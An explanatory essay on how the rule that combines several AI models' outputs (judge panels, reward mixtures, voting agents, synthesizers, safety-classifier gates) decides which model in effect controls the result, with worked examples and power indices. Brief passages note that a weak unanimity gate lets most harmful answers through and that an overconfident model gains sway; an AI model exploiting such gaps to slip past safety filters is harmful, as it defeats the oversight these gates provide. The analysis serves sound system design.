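# How the rule that combines several AI models' outputs determines which model decides

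## What an aggregation rule is, and what it means for one component to decide

An aggregation rule is the procedure a system uses to turn the outputs of several models into one result. A company that grades chatbot answers with three language models needs such a rule to combine the grades. So does a developer who trains a model on two reward signals at once, or who lets five agents vote on the next step of a task. The same outputs can produce different results under different rules, even when each model's share of the vote stays the same. The shares usually given in descriptions of these systems, such as one vote in three, can therefore be a poor guide to which model decides the result.

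The problem is older than language models. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (Georgiou, 2015) treats a set of trained classifiers as a committee playing a voting game, and lists the common ways of combining their outputs, including the minimum, maximum, median, average and majority vote. Systems built from language models use the same rules, and four kinds matter here.

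A *judge panel* is a set of language models that each grade or compare outputs. Developers use panels because a single judge may have systematic biases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this reason for drawing judges from different model families and taking the majority verdict. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, supports the practice. Under the theorem, adding advisers makes the majority more reliable if they err independently and each is right more often than not. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) applies this result to AI.

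A *reward mixture* combines several reward signals into the single signal on which a developer trains a model. Developers need one when they want several qualities at once, such as correctness and brevity, because the training algorithm works on one number. A single reward signal can also contain an aggregation rule. For example, a process reward model scores each step of a solution, and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) describes adding the scores and keeping only the lowest as the two usual ways to get a total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) surveys work that treats the whole of training on human feedback as an aggregation problem for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions. Part of the theory's appeal is that it makes a rule's value judgements explicit.

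*Agents that vote* work on a shared problem, often discuss it, and then each cast a vote. People build such teams hoping that models with different training know different things. The last kind of system has a *synthesizer*, a model that reads the other components' outputs and writes the final answer. In Perplexity's Model Council, three models answer a query and a synthesizer merges their answers, according to Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*. A synthesizer is attractive because it can use the good parts of every draft, but, as *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) points out, its answer can also differ from all of them.

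A *component*, such as a judge, a voting agent or a drafting model, is any model, classifier, reward function or agent whose output feeds into a joint result. The *aggregation rule* is everything that happens between those outputs and the result, including rescaling, thresholds, tie-breaking and the handling of missing outputs. The definition has to be this wide because a label such as "the median" can leave out part of the rule. For example, *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score legal consultations, but excludes a judge when the model under test comes from the same vendor. It then takes the median of three scores, or the mean of two if a judge was excluded. A component's *nominal weight* is its share of the decision on paper, which in this panel is one third, or one half when a judge is excluded.

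### Three judges, three winners

Suppose three judges, each with a nominal weight of one third, score three candidate answers, X, Y and Z, from 0 to 10. Judge A scores X far above the other two answers. Judges B and C give identical scores, with Y slightly above the others.

| | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 | 3 | 6 | X |
| Judge B | 4 | 6 | 5 | Y |
| Judge C | 4 | 6 | 5 | Y |
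| Mean score | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.33 | X |
| Median score | 4 | 6 | 5 | Y |
| Number of first choices | 1 | 2 | 0 | Y |
| Lowest score | 4 | 3 | 5 | Z |
| Mean after standardising | −0.39 | 0.43 | −0.04 | Y |

X wins under the mean, though only judge A scores it highest. A scores X 7 points above Y, while B and C each score Y 2 points above X. X therefore leads by 3 points in the sum and 1 point in the mean. A's choice wins only because A spreads its scores over more of the scale.

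The median is the middle score for each answer, so it doesn't matter how far away the other scores are. A's 10 for X has no more effect than a 5 would, and Y wins, as it does when the system counts first choices. A system that picks the answer with the highest minimum score chooses Z, which was no judge's first choice but which every judge scored at least 5.

The last row of the table looks like housekeeping. To standardise a judge's scores, one subtracts that judge's own average and divides by that judge's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A's average is 6.33 and its standard deviation 2.87, so its scores become 1.28, −1.16 and −0.12. B and C have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so theirs become −1.22, 1.22 and 0. Averaging these numbers gives the win to Y. A developer who adds a line of code to "normalise the scores" has taken the decision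 from A and given it to B and C, and may well think that nothing of substance has changed. (Something else has gone too. Perhaps A gave X a 10 because X really was far better, and standardising throws that information away.)

Standardising does not guarantee equal influence either. *Purely analytic composites* (2026), a study of how to build an index from several indicators, cites an earlier finding that even standardised indicators need not contribute to the total in proportion to their weights, because their contributions depend on the correlations between them as well as on their spread. In the example, B and C agree on everything, so after standardising they act as a single judge with two thirds of the weight.

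Georgiou holds that averages are fairly safe against one bad component, because a single severe error has little effect on a sum, and even less in a larger committee. That is plausible for a large group of classifiers that all output probabilities, but A's win shows that it need not hold for three judges who are free to use a ten-point scale as they like.

Real panels behave like the example often enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues compared the median, which they used, with the mean on 31,640 scores for whether a legal memo dealt with points that experts had listed. The two differed by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 51.3% of cases. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67, a score that none of them gave.

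Equal nominal weights do not settle which component decides. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) observes that people who build composite indices know that weights do not measure importance, yet set them as if they did. It compares the importance each variable should have with the importance it turns out to have, and reports the gap as a single statistic. The gap was 0.42 and 0.36 for two well-known university rankings, 0.63 for the 2009 version of a human development index, and 0.02 for the 2010 version. In most of the cases examined, no set of nominal weights would have produced the intended importance, so adjusting the weights is not a reliable fix. There is no perfect rule to use instead, because Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

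### Pivotal components, dictators, vetoes and dummies

*Effective influence* is how much the final result changes when a component's output changes. Under the mean, A has a lot of influence, because Y wins if A is removed, while X still wins if B or C is removed instead. Under the median, A has none in this case, because B and C give matching scores, which hold the medians at 4, 6 and 5 whatever A outputs.

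A component is *pivotal* on a case if changing its output alone would change the result. In a 2–1 vote between two options, each of the two judges in the majority is pivotal, while in a 3–0 vote no judge is. With scores, whether a component is pivotal depends on which changes we allow. B could have changed which option had the higher mean by giving X a 0 and Y a 10, but its actual scores were too mild to affect the outcome. An account of who decided therefore needs to distinguish the influence a component could have had from the influence its actual output had.

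For yes-or-no votes there is a standard way to turn this into a number. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) defines a voter's influence as the fraction of all possible inputs on which that voter is pivotal. In a majority of three, a judge is pivotal when the other two split, which they do in two of their four possible combinations, so each judge has an influence of one half. Actual judges do not produce every combination equally often. If each is independently right 80% of the time, two of them split on only 32% of cases, and the remaining judge is pivotal on 32% rather than 50%. (Power indices, first devised for assemblies with weighted votes, build on the same kind of count.)

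A *dictator* is a component whose output fixes the result whatever the others output. If three judges have 5, 1 and 1 votes, the judge with 5 is a dictator. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) notes that a dictator's influence is 1, the highest value possible. A component is *dictator-like* if its output fixes the result in nearly all cases. An example is a synthesizer that nearly always returns its own first draft, whatever the other drafts contain.

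A *veto* is the power to block a result alone, without the power to bring one about. When the highest minimum wins, any judge can block an answer by giving it a 0, but A's 10 did not help X. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a veto on a panel of judges that had to recognise when the evidence on a question conflicts. Under majority voting, the panel caught 77.3% of the conflicting cases, and often a single judge had noticed the conflict but was outvoted. Letting any one judge block a definite verdict raised the figure to 89.3%, but accuracy on the cases without a conflict fell from 78.0% to 67.0%. Systems that multiply their classifiers' probabilities can create a veto unintentionally, because a single estimate near zero brings the whole product near zero.

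A *dummy* is a component that is never pivotal, whatever its nominal weight. If four judges have 3, 3, 3 and 1 votes and choose between two options by majority, the first three always split 9–0 or 6–3. The fourth judge's vote cannot reverse either result, so that judge is a dummy despite having 10% of the votes.

### Why the authority is hidden

A decides under the mean. Nobody conceals this, but no weight or role description shows it. The configuration lists three judges at one third each, and their instructions may be identical. One can discover that A decides only by varying the rule or an input and checking whether the result changes.

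The settings of coding agents can also easily mislead a reader about what authority the system has and who holds it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures what a system has the authority to do, how much of that requires several participants to act together, and how much each participant holds. OpenCode's Build and Plan configurations have different workflows and permissions, but they scored the same on the first two measures. In Codex, switching on Full Access barely extended the system's authority but concentrated it heavily in one assistant.

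Sometimes nobody has written the rule down. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In one case the ratings were 0, 4, 1, 4, 2 and 4, 2, 9, 4, 2. The third option has the highest sum, 10, and the fourth has the highest minimum, 4. Du tested 1,200 sets of ratings on which the highest-sum and highest-minimum rules disagree. When the request did not mention who should settle the trade-off, the models named a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user reserved that choice, the models named a single option once in 3,600 responses and almost always laid out the alternatives and asked.

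The models applied either rule without error in 1,500 trials when told which to use, but they diverged when left to choose. On the case above, when explicitly given the choice, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus picked the option with the highest sum, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked the one with the highest minimum. Repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Du's inputs were people's ratings rather than other models' outputs, but a synthesizer that isn't told how to weigh its drafts is in much the same position, and it may have no stable rule to write down.

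*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) traced 917 model outputs through 40 agentic systems and found that 48% are used to decide what the program does next. Of those, 73% go only to the program or to other models, so no user sees them before they take effect.

### Influence is not accuracy

A system in which one component decides nearly everything may still work well, because a component's effective influence is how much it moves the result, which is separate from whether the result is right. We don't know from the three-judge example which answer is best. If it is X, the mean got it right because of A, and the median got it wrong.

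There is an exact result on how much say a component ought to have. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate it for a choice between two options that are equally likely to be correct, with experts who err independently. If expert *i* is right with probability *p*, the weights that minimise errors are

*w* = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that, for a group of three, a simple majority beats leaving the decision to one expert if the weights of any two members add up to more than the weight of the third. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker judges together have much less weight than the strongest. The best rule therefore always follows the strongest judge, which makes that judge a dictator.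 A majority vote among the three would be right 79.2% of the time, almost eleven points less than the strongest judge alone. The two weaker judges would each have to be right more than 75% of the time before a majority vote did better than that judge.

Of the argument's assumptions, Berend and Kontorovich single out independence as the truly restrictive one. In practice, a designer also has to estimate each *p* from a track record. The argument justifies giving a model more influence only when it is more accurate. A's influence under the mean came from its habit of using the whole scale, which is not evidence of accuracy.

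Experiments with teams of agents suggest that spreading influence evenly can make a team less accurate than its best member but also protect it from a bad one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then take a majority vote. On standard question sets, the teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when told which member that was, because they averaged expert and non-expert views. The same averaging meant that a team with one saboteur lost very little. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents, each holding some of the facts, voted for the right option in only 17% to 36% of runs with most models, and in about 85% with the best model. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This gap is less clearly due to voting,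 because part of it comes from facts that never entered the discussion, and an agent without those facts would not have done better by deciding alone.

Accuracy can also depend on an aggregation rule when it is measured against the combined marks of a panel. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked answers from the Thai bar exam, and on one contested answer they gave 1, 7 and 8. Their mean is 5.33, and the three reference AI judges gave similar marks, between 5.5 and 6. A developer who selects AI judges by their agreement with the examiners' mean will favour the reading that two of the three examiners share. An AI judge that read the regulations as the dissenting examiner did would be scored as less accurate and rejected, even if that examiner was right about the law.

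## Gates, ties, missing votes and the order of steps

A configuration file usually lists the judges and gives a word such as "majority". To find the rule in force, one has to follow a single case from the components' raw outputs to the result, and write down every point at which the software makes a choice. Seven questions cover most of these points:

1. Which candidates reach the vote, and what can remove one beforehand?
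2. How does the software turn each component's output into a vote or a score?
3. What happens to abstentions, failed calls and outputs the software can't read?
4. Which components sit out, and does the rule change when they do?
5. How many votes does a result need, and out of what total?
6. What happens in a tie?
7. If there are several criteria, does the system combine the judges first or the criteria first?

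Gates, ties, missing votes and the order of steps can each decide a case. In the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z, Y wins when the system counts first choices. If a filter removes Y before the vote, Z beats X 2–1 because judges B and C both prefer it. The filter has a nominal weight of zero, but it can veto any candidate. Rounding can also matter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) rounds one judge's scores "half to even", so 0.5 becomes 0 and 1.5 becomes 2.

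*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) states its committee's rule in full, so readers can work out which model decides. Three models answer yes or no and state a confidence between 0 and 1. Qwen3.5 has a weight of 6, Mistral Small 4 has 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 has 2, and the software multiplies each weight by the model's confidence. The side with more weight wins, a tie counts as "no", and the software drops failed calls. At equal confidence, Qwen3.5 outweighs the other two by 6 to 5, so it is a dictator. If its call fails, Mistral decides by 3 to 2, and DeepSeek-R1 decides only if both other calls fail. When confidence differs, Qwen3.5 can lose. Two fully confident opponents defeat it if its own confidence is below 0.83. Because each model's stated confidence affects its own weight, an overconfident model gains influence.

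### Gates

A gate either lets an item through or blocks it. Suppose three classifiers screen answers for harmful content. Each flags 5% of harmless answers (false alarms) and fails to flag 20% of harmful ones (misses), and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 5% | 20% |
| Any flag blocks | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| A majority of flags blocks | 0.73% | 10.4% |
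| Only three flags block | 0.01% | 48.8% |

Under the any-flag rule, an answer gets through only if none of the three classifiers flags it. This happens for 0.95³ = 85.7% of harmless answers and 0.2³ = 0.8% of harmful ones. The majority rule lets a harmful answer through when at least two classifiers miss it, which happens in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. The unanimity rule blocks a harmful answer only if all three classifiers flag it, which happens in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases.

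The practical effect of these rates depends on how common harmful answers are. If 100 answers in 10,000 are harmful, the any-flag rule blocks 99 of them and 1,412 harmless ones. The majority rule blocks 90 harmful answers and 72 harmless ones, and the unanimity rule blocks 51 harmful answers and 1 harmless one.

The any-flag rule gives every classifier a veto, and the classifier that flags most often uses its veto most. If one of the three flags 20% of harmless answers instead of 5%, the gate's false-alarm rate rises to 27.8%. That classifier is the only one to flag 18.1% of harmless answers, against 3.8% for each of the others, so it causes about two thirds of the wrongful blocks by itself. The other two cannot overrule it, however accurate they are. Unanimity has the opposite weakness, since a classifier that never flags anything stops the gate from blocking any answer.

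If we write a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, the any-flag rule takes the highest value, the majority rule the median and unanimity the lowest. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, treat all three as quantile rules, which pick the value at a fixed position in the sorted list. They cite an earlier result that a different position can beat the median when the group's members are biased in the same direction.

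Language models that judge other models' work often have such a bias and approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a rule that rejects on four "invalid" votes caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The threshold of four came from the human labels, so a new panel would need its own labels to set it.

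More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no threshold could have caught all of it. If each judge had independently caught 20% of it, only about 4% would have got past them all. Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The figures in the table are therefore best read as showing the direction in which each rule shifts the errors.

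### A veto for the judge that sees a conflict

*Cherry-pick Override* tested a gate of this kind on fact-checking. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each read a claim and the evidence on it, then chose one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The majority verdict won, and a three-way split counted as "conflicting". Of the 285 claims, the dataset labels 150 as conflicting and 100 as clearly supported or refuted.

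The panel wrongly took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. The votes are fully recorded for 27 of these. In 14, all three judges took the same side, so no way of counting their votes would have helped. In the other 13 (48%), one judge did not take a side and the other two outvoted it. One such claim was that waving the British flag will lead to arrest. The evidence mostly refutes this, but it also describes flag displays in Northern Ireland that the police have treated as a public-order matter. One judge answered "conflicting" and the other two answered "refuted", so the panel returned "refuted".

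The veto described earlier is a conflict-if-any rule, which labels a claim "conflicting" if any model votes that way. It raised recall, the share of conflicting claims labelled correctly, from 0.773 to 0.893, but lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 0.780 to 0.670. Both figures were slightly lower, at 0.860 and 0.650, when a separate checking model held the veto instead.

The rule gained 18 claims and lost 11, but on a sample with unusually many conflicts. In the dataset's development split, 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. At the same rates, the rule would gain about 5 claims there and lose about 47. It could still be worth using where a false verdict does much more damage than a needless "conflicting" label.

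The labels are uncertain too. When two reviewers independently relabelled 20 of the claims, one labelled three as "conflicting" and the other labelled two, with none in common. The judges' instructions also affect how readily each judge uses its veto, so a designer can change the gate by editing a prompt, without touching the voting code. The standard prompt urged judges to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. With that prompt, four newer models tested individually took a side on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. With a neutral description of the four verdicts, they took a side on 59% to 64%.

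### Missing votes and abstentions

Software can count a missing vote as a "no", drop it and shrink the total, or treat it as a separate category. Missing votes can make two otherwise equivalent rules give different results. When all 14 judges vote "valid" or "invalid", rejecting feedback on four "invalid" votes is the same as requiring eleven "valid" votes to accept it. But if ten judges vote "valid", one votes "invalid" and three return nothing usable, the first rule accepts the feedback and the second rejects it.

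In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, mostly because of formatting. For each of six models, they compared the share of feedback accepted by the panel with the share accepted by human experts. Under majority voting, the largest gap was 14.8 percentage points. Repairing labels until only 3.5% were missing cut it to 4.8 points without changing any judge's opinion. Missing votes had little effect on the four-vote veto, because it counts only the "invalid" votes that judges cast. When a rule counts a missing vote as a rejection, the judge with the most formatting failures becomes the strictest on the panel.

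Dropping votes can also change a result. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), judges compare two candidates and may also answer "tie". Suppose one of four votes is for the first candidate, two are for "tie" and one is unreadable. The result is a tie if the most common answer wins, but the first candidate wins with its single vote if the software first removes the "tie" and unreadable votes.

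The choice of rule can reverse an experiment's conclusion. The same study compared a Qwen model's accuracy at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are. On a pool of 40 items, accuracy changed by −1.88 percentage points when the most common answer won and by −4.69 when only votes for a candidate counted. It changed by +7.97 under a third rule, which also picks a winner when the candidates split the votes 2–2.

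Unlike a failed call, an abstention can carry information. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* counts the two separately. On one set of dialogues, nearly all the language models' abstentions were on one criterion, how well the system recovered from errors. Another judge abstained on that criterion for 17 of 25 dialogues, and it leaned more towards "not applicable" when more of the five human raters had chosen that answer. Presumably many of these dialogues contained no error to recover from, so counting the abstentions as failures would penalise the system for making no mistakes.

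A recusal deliberately removes a judge and can change the combining rule, as when Zhang and colleagues switch from the median to the mean. It can also make ties possible. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses three judges to decide whether answers meet individual requirements. When one judge is removed, the other two disagree on 11% to 22% of the requirements, depending on which judge is absent. The result for those requirements then depends entirely on how the software handles ties.

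### Ties

In a panel of four judges where a tie counts as rejection, any two can block an answer, but three are needed to approve it. If all 16 combinations of votes were equally likely, the panel would approve in 5 of them and reject in 11, even though each judge approves half the time.

Adding a judge to make a panel more reliable can therefore also make it stricter by accident. Suppose each judge independently approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Three judges voting by majority approve 89.6% of the good answers and 10.4% of the bad. With a fourth judge of the same quality, and ties counting as rejection, the panel approves 81.9% of the good answers and 2.7% of the bad, so it rejects nearly twice as many good answers as before.

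The tie rule also changes when a component is pivotal. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, shows that in an even-sized panel of this kind, where a tie means rejection, a single changed vote can change the outcome only if exactly half the judges approve, or one more than half. With four judges, those are approve–reject splits of 2–2 and 3–1. At 1–3, one changed vote can at most produce a tie, so the panel still rejects.

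Shu checked this on six-judge panels that assessed whether computer code was correct, by replacing one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running some tests on the code. Accuracy rose by 30.1 percentage points on 3–3 votes, by 0.8 on 4–2 votes for approval, and not at all on 2–4 votes. Rejection was also a poor default for these ties. Replacing a random judge's vote can reverse a tied rejection only half the time, so a gain of 30.1 points means that at least 60% of the tied solutions were correct. A designer choosing a default has to consider both how often tied cases are good and how harmful each kind of error is.

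An odd number of judges can still tie when they have more than two labels to choose from. *SLMJury* (2026) has three judges choose among "correct", "incorrect" and "undefined", and counts a three-way split as "undefined". A panel that takes the median of an even number of scores has a similar problem, because there are two middle scores. Dietrich and List give three options: choose one of the two by a fixed rule, accept anything between them, or pick one at random. Always taking the lower middle score makes the panel slightly harsher.

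Ties between candidate answers also need a rule. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) studies a vote in two stages, first within clusters of models and then between the clusters, and either stage can end in a tie. It compares fixed rules, such as alphabetical order or abstaining, with a random choice among the tied answers. A random choice scores the average of the tied answers, so a fixed rule does better only if it picks better answers than average. Nothing about alphabetical order makes that likely, and if the options have letters, it always picks A over D. Random choice avoids this bias, but the same votes can give different results on different runs.

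### Combining the judges first or the criteria first

Many panels grade with a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. Suppose three judges disagree about an answer, which passes only if it is both accurate and safe.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | pass |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | fail |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | fail |
| Majority | yes | yes | fail |

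If the system takes a majority on each criterion and then applies the rubric, the judges find the answer accurate by 2–1 and safe by 2–1, so it passes. If each judge applies the rubric and the system takes a majority of the overall verdicts, the answer fails by 2–1, even though the judges, their votes on the criteria and the rubric are the same. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate it with a court deciding whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. In another of their examples, every member of a group rejects a proposal because one of its three conditions fails, but each member objects to a different condition, so every condition has majority support. A rubric graded criterion by criterion could therefore pass an answer that every judge would fail.

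When an answer has to meet every criterion, voting on each criterion is always more lenient than voting on overall verdicts. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that any answer that passes on overall verdicts also passes criterion by criterion, because the judges who passed it overall approved every part of it. If a rubric instead blocks an answer for being hateful or dangerous, any answer blocked criterion by criterion is also blocked on overall verdicts, but the converse doesn't hold. If one judge finds an answer only hateful, another only dangerous and a third neither, two of the three would block it overall, but neither criterion has a majority, so voting on each criterion lets it through.

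The problem also arises with numerical scores. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the two. The medians of the first two estimates are €106,000 and 26 million, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Means fail here too, but they work if the overall mark is a weighted sum of the criteria and every judge scores every criterion, because the weighted sum of the means then equals the mean of the weighted sums.

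Changing the voting rule does not avoid the choice. Dietrich and List prove that, when three or more questions depend on one another, no rule can meet all six of a set of modest conditions. The rule must accept any consistent judgments from the members, return consistent judgments itself, treat all members alike, and treat alike any two sets of judgments between which the group is divided. It must also settle each question only by the votes on that question, and keep its result when another member comes to agree with it. A dictatorship meets every condition except equal treatment of the members. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) recall earlier results showing that, when questions are linked strongly enough, dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies a few natural conditions.

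Voting on overall verdicts suits a system that needs only a decision and for which a wrong pass is a serious error. It never passes an answer that most judges would reject, but the result comes without reasons. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that this order leaves the panel's view of the separate criteria unspecified, and *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) remarks that this may be enough in law but not for aggregation in general. Also reporting the majority view on each criterion would not help in the example, because the report would describe the failed answer as both accurate and safe.

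Voting per criterion gives a verdict that always follows from the stated reasons, which helps when a developer or another model has to fix what went wrong. It also corrects each judge's mistakes before they can combine. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on each criterion, independently. An answer that is accurate and safe passes 80.3% of the time when judges vote per criterion and 70.5% when they vote on overall verdicts. An answer that is accurate but unsafe passes 9.3% of the time with per-criterion voting and 6.9% with overall verdicts. With five criteria, a fully satisfactory answer passes 57.7% of the time with per-criterion voting but only 25.2% with overall verdicts, because a mistake on any one of the five criteria makes a judge fail the answer.

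Voting per criterion also lets a designer set a different threshold for each one. The designer could decide accuracy by majority but let any single judge block an answer as unsafe. In the example, judge 2's "no" on safety would then fail the answer, and the system could report the reason.

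## Measuring how much each component decides

A designer who has written down the rule a system uses can measure how much each component decides under it. The four available measures are how often a component agrees with the final result, a power index calculated from the voting rule, how often the component is pivotal in real cases, and, when the system adds up scores, the component's share of the variance in the total. These measures often give different results, and agreement is the most misleading of them, although it is the easiest to collect.

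### Agreement with the final result

Most logs hold each judge's verdict next to the panel's, so it is easy to count how often the two match. But a component can match the result without affecting it. *Voting in the European Union* points out that even a dummy ends up on the winning side half the time when votes are random, and suggests measuring influence by how far a voter exceeds one half. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the exact relation. If every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, then

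probability of agreeing with the result = ½ + ½ × probability of being pivotal.

In a majority of three, each judge is pivotal half the time and therefore agrees with the result 75% of the time.

Napel stresses that the relation fails once votes lean one way or depend on one another. The votes of competent judges do both, because the judges respond to the same facts and are usually right. Suppose that every judge in the earlier panel with 3, 3, 3 and 1 votes, where the judge with one vote is a dummy, is independently right 80% of the time. Each judge with three votes then agrees with the panel in 84% of cases, and the dummy agrees in 73.8%. If the dummy is instead right 95% of the time, it agrees in 85.6% of cases, and ranking the judges by agreement would put it first.

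### The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

A power index depends only on the voting rule, not on how the components actually vote. Suppose each component votes yes or no with a fixed weight, and the result is "yes" if the yes votes have a total weight of at least *q*, the quota. A *coalition* is a set of components that vote yes, and it wins if its total weight reaches the quota. A component has a *swing* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it.

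The *Banzhaf index* of a component in a panel of *n* is

*β* = (number of coalitions in which the component has a swing) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The denominator is the number of ways the other components can vote, so the index equals a voter's influence, as defined earlier. Dividing a component's number of swings by the total for all components gives its Banzhaf share, and the shares add up to 100%.

The *Shapley-Shubik index* counts orders instead of coalitions. Imagine that the components vote yes one after another, in random order. The component whose vote first brings the total up to the quota is the pivotal one, and the index is the fraction of all *n*! orders in which a given component has that position. In terms of coalitions, each swing in a winning coalition of size *s* counts

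(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!

so swings in very small and very large coalitions count for more than swings in middling ones. Napel recalls the original motive for this. Supporters of a bill join one at a time, and the last one needed can demand concessions. Judges that vote once and separately do not bargain like this, but the index has another justification, in terms of how similar the voters are, which suits them better.

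Suppose a panel has four components, K, L, M and N, with 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes. Under a simple majority, the quota is 4. The winning coalitions are KL, KM, KN, KLM, KLN, KMN, LMN and KLMN. K has a swing in six of them, and L, M and N have swings in two each.

| | K (3 votes) | L (2 votes) | M (1 vote) | N (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 43% | 29% | 14% | 14% |
| Quota 4: Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
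| Quota 4: Banzhaf share | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Quota 4: Shapley-Shubik | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Quota 5: Banzhaf index | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Quota 5: Banzhaf share | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Quota 5: Shapley-Shubik | 58% | 25% | 8% | 8% |

With a quota of 4, L has exactly as much influence as M or N, even if a developer gave it two votes because it is the more accurate model. K's choice wins if any one other model agrees with it, and L, M and N can outvote K only if all three agree.

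With a quota of 5, L's extra vote starts to matter, because K and L can pass an item together, while K needs both M and N if L votes no. K also gains a veto, since the other three have only four votes between them. K's Banzhaf share doesn't reflect this veto, because it is 50% at both quotas. The unnormalised index even falls, from 0.75 to 0.625, because it averages K's power to block an item with its power to pass one. K's "no" now always blocks, but its "yes" succeeds for only five of the eight ways the others can vote, down from seven. Vetoes therefore have to be counted separately. Napel also warns against reading much into shares, because the index can no longer be interpreted as a probability once it is divided by the total.

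Small changes to weights or quotas can drastically change how much each component decides. With weights 4, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4, the component with four votes is a dictator. Its index is 1 and the others' are 0, though together they hold three of the seven votes. With weights 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a quota of 16, the component with one vote is a dummy, because any two larger components reach the quota without it and one larger component can't reach the quota with it. If the designer requires a two-thirds majority as a precaution, the quota becomes 21. Two larger components then fall one vote short, so any three of the four components are needed to reach the quota. The component with one vote is now pivotal as often as those with ten, and all four have an index of 3/8.

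For a panel of ordinary size, a computer can list every coalition. Napel describes faster counting methods for larger bodies, and random sampling of coalitions also works.

### Contribution to accuracy

In a panel with equal votes, a power index gives every member the same value, however accurate its verdicts are. In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) instead use the Banzhaf and Shapley formulas to measure how much each classifier adds to the accuracy of an ensemble in which the most common label wins and a random choice breaks ties.

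The calculation starts from a test case whose correct label is known and assigns a value to every possible subset of the classifiers. This value is the probability that the subset, voting alone, would return the correct label. With two classes, it is 1 if most of the subset votes for the correct label, ½ if the subset ties, and 0 if most of it votes for the wrong one. With more classes, if *k* labels tie and one of them is correct, the value is 1/*k*. The empty subset has a value of 0 by convention. A classifier's Banzhaf value is the average change in value when it joins a subset of the others, and the final figure averages this over all the test cases.

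Calculating this directly would mean going through 2ⁿ subsets, but with two classes there is a short formula. Let *n*₊ classifiers be right and *n*₋ wrong, and let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Then

each right classifier gets ( C(*n*, *n*₋) + 1 ) / 2ⁿ,

each wrong classifier gets −( C(*n*, *n*₊) − 1 ) / 2ⁿ.

The formula is simple because a right classifier that joins a non-empty subset can raise the subset's value only by ½, either by turning a one-vote deficit into a tie or by breaking a tie. This happens for C(*n*, *n*₋) subsets, counting the empty one as a tie. The extra 1 corrects for the empty subset, where the gain is 1 rather than ½.

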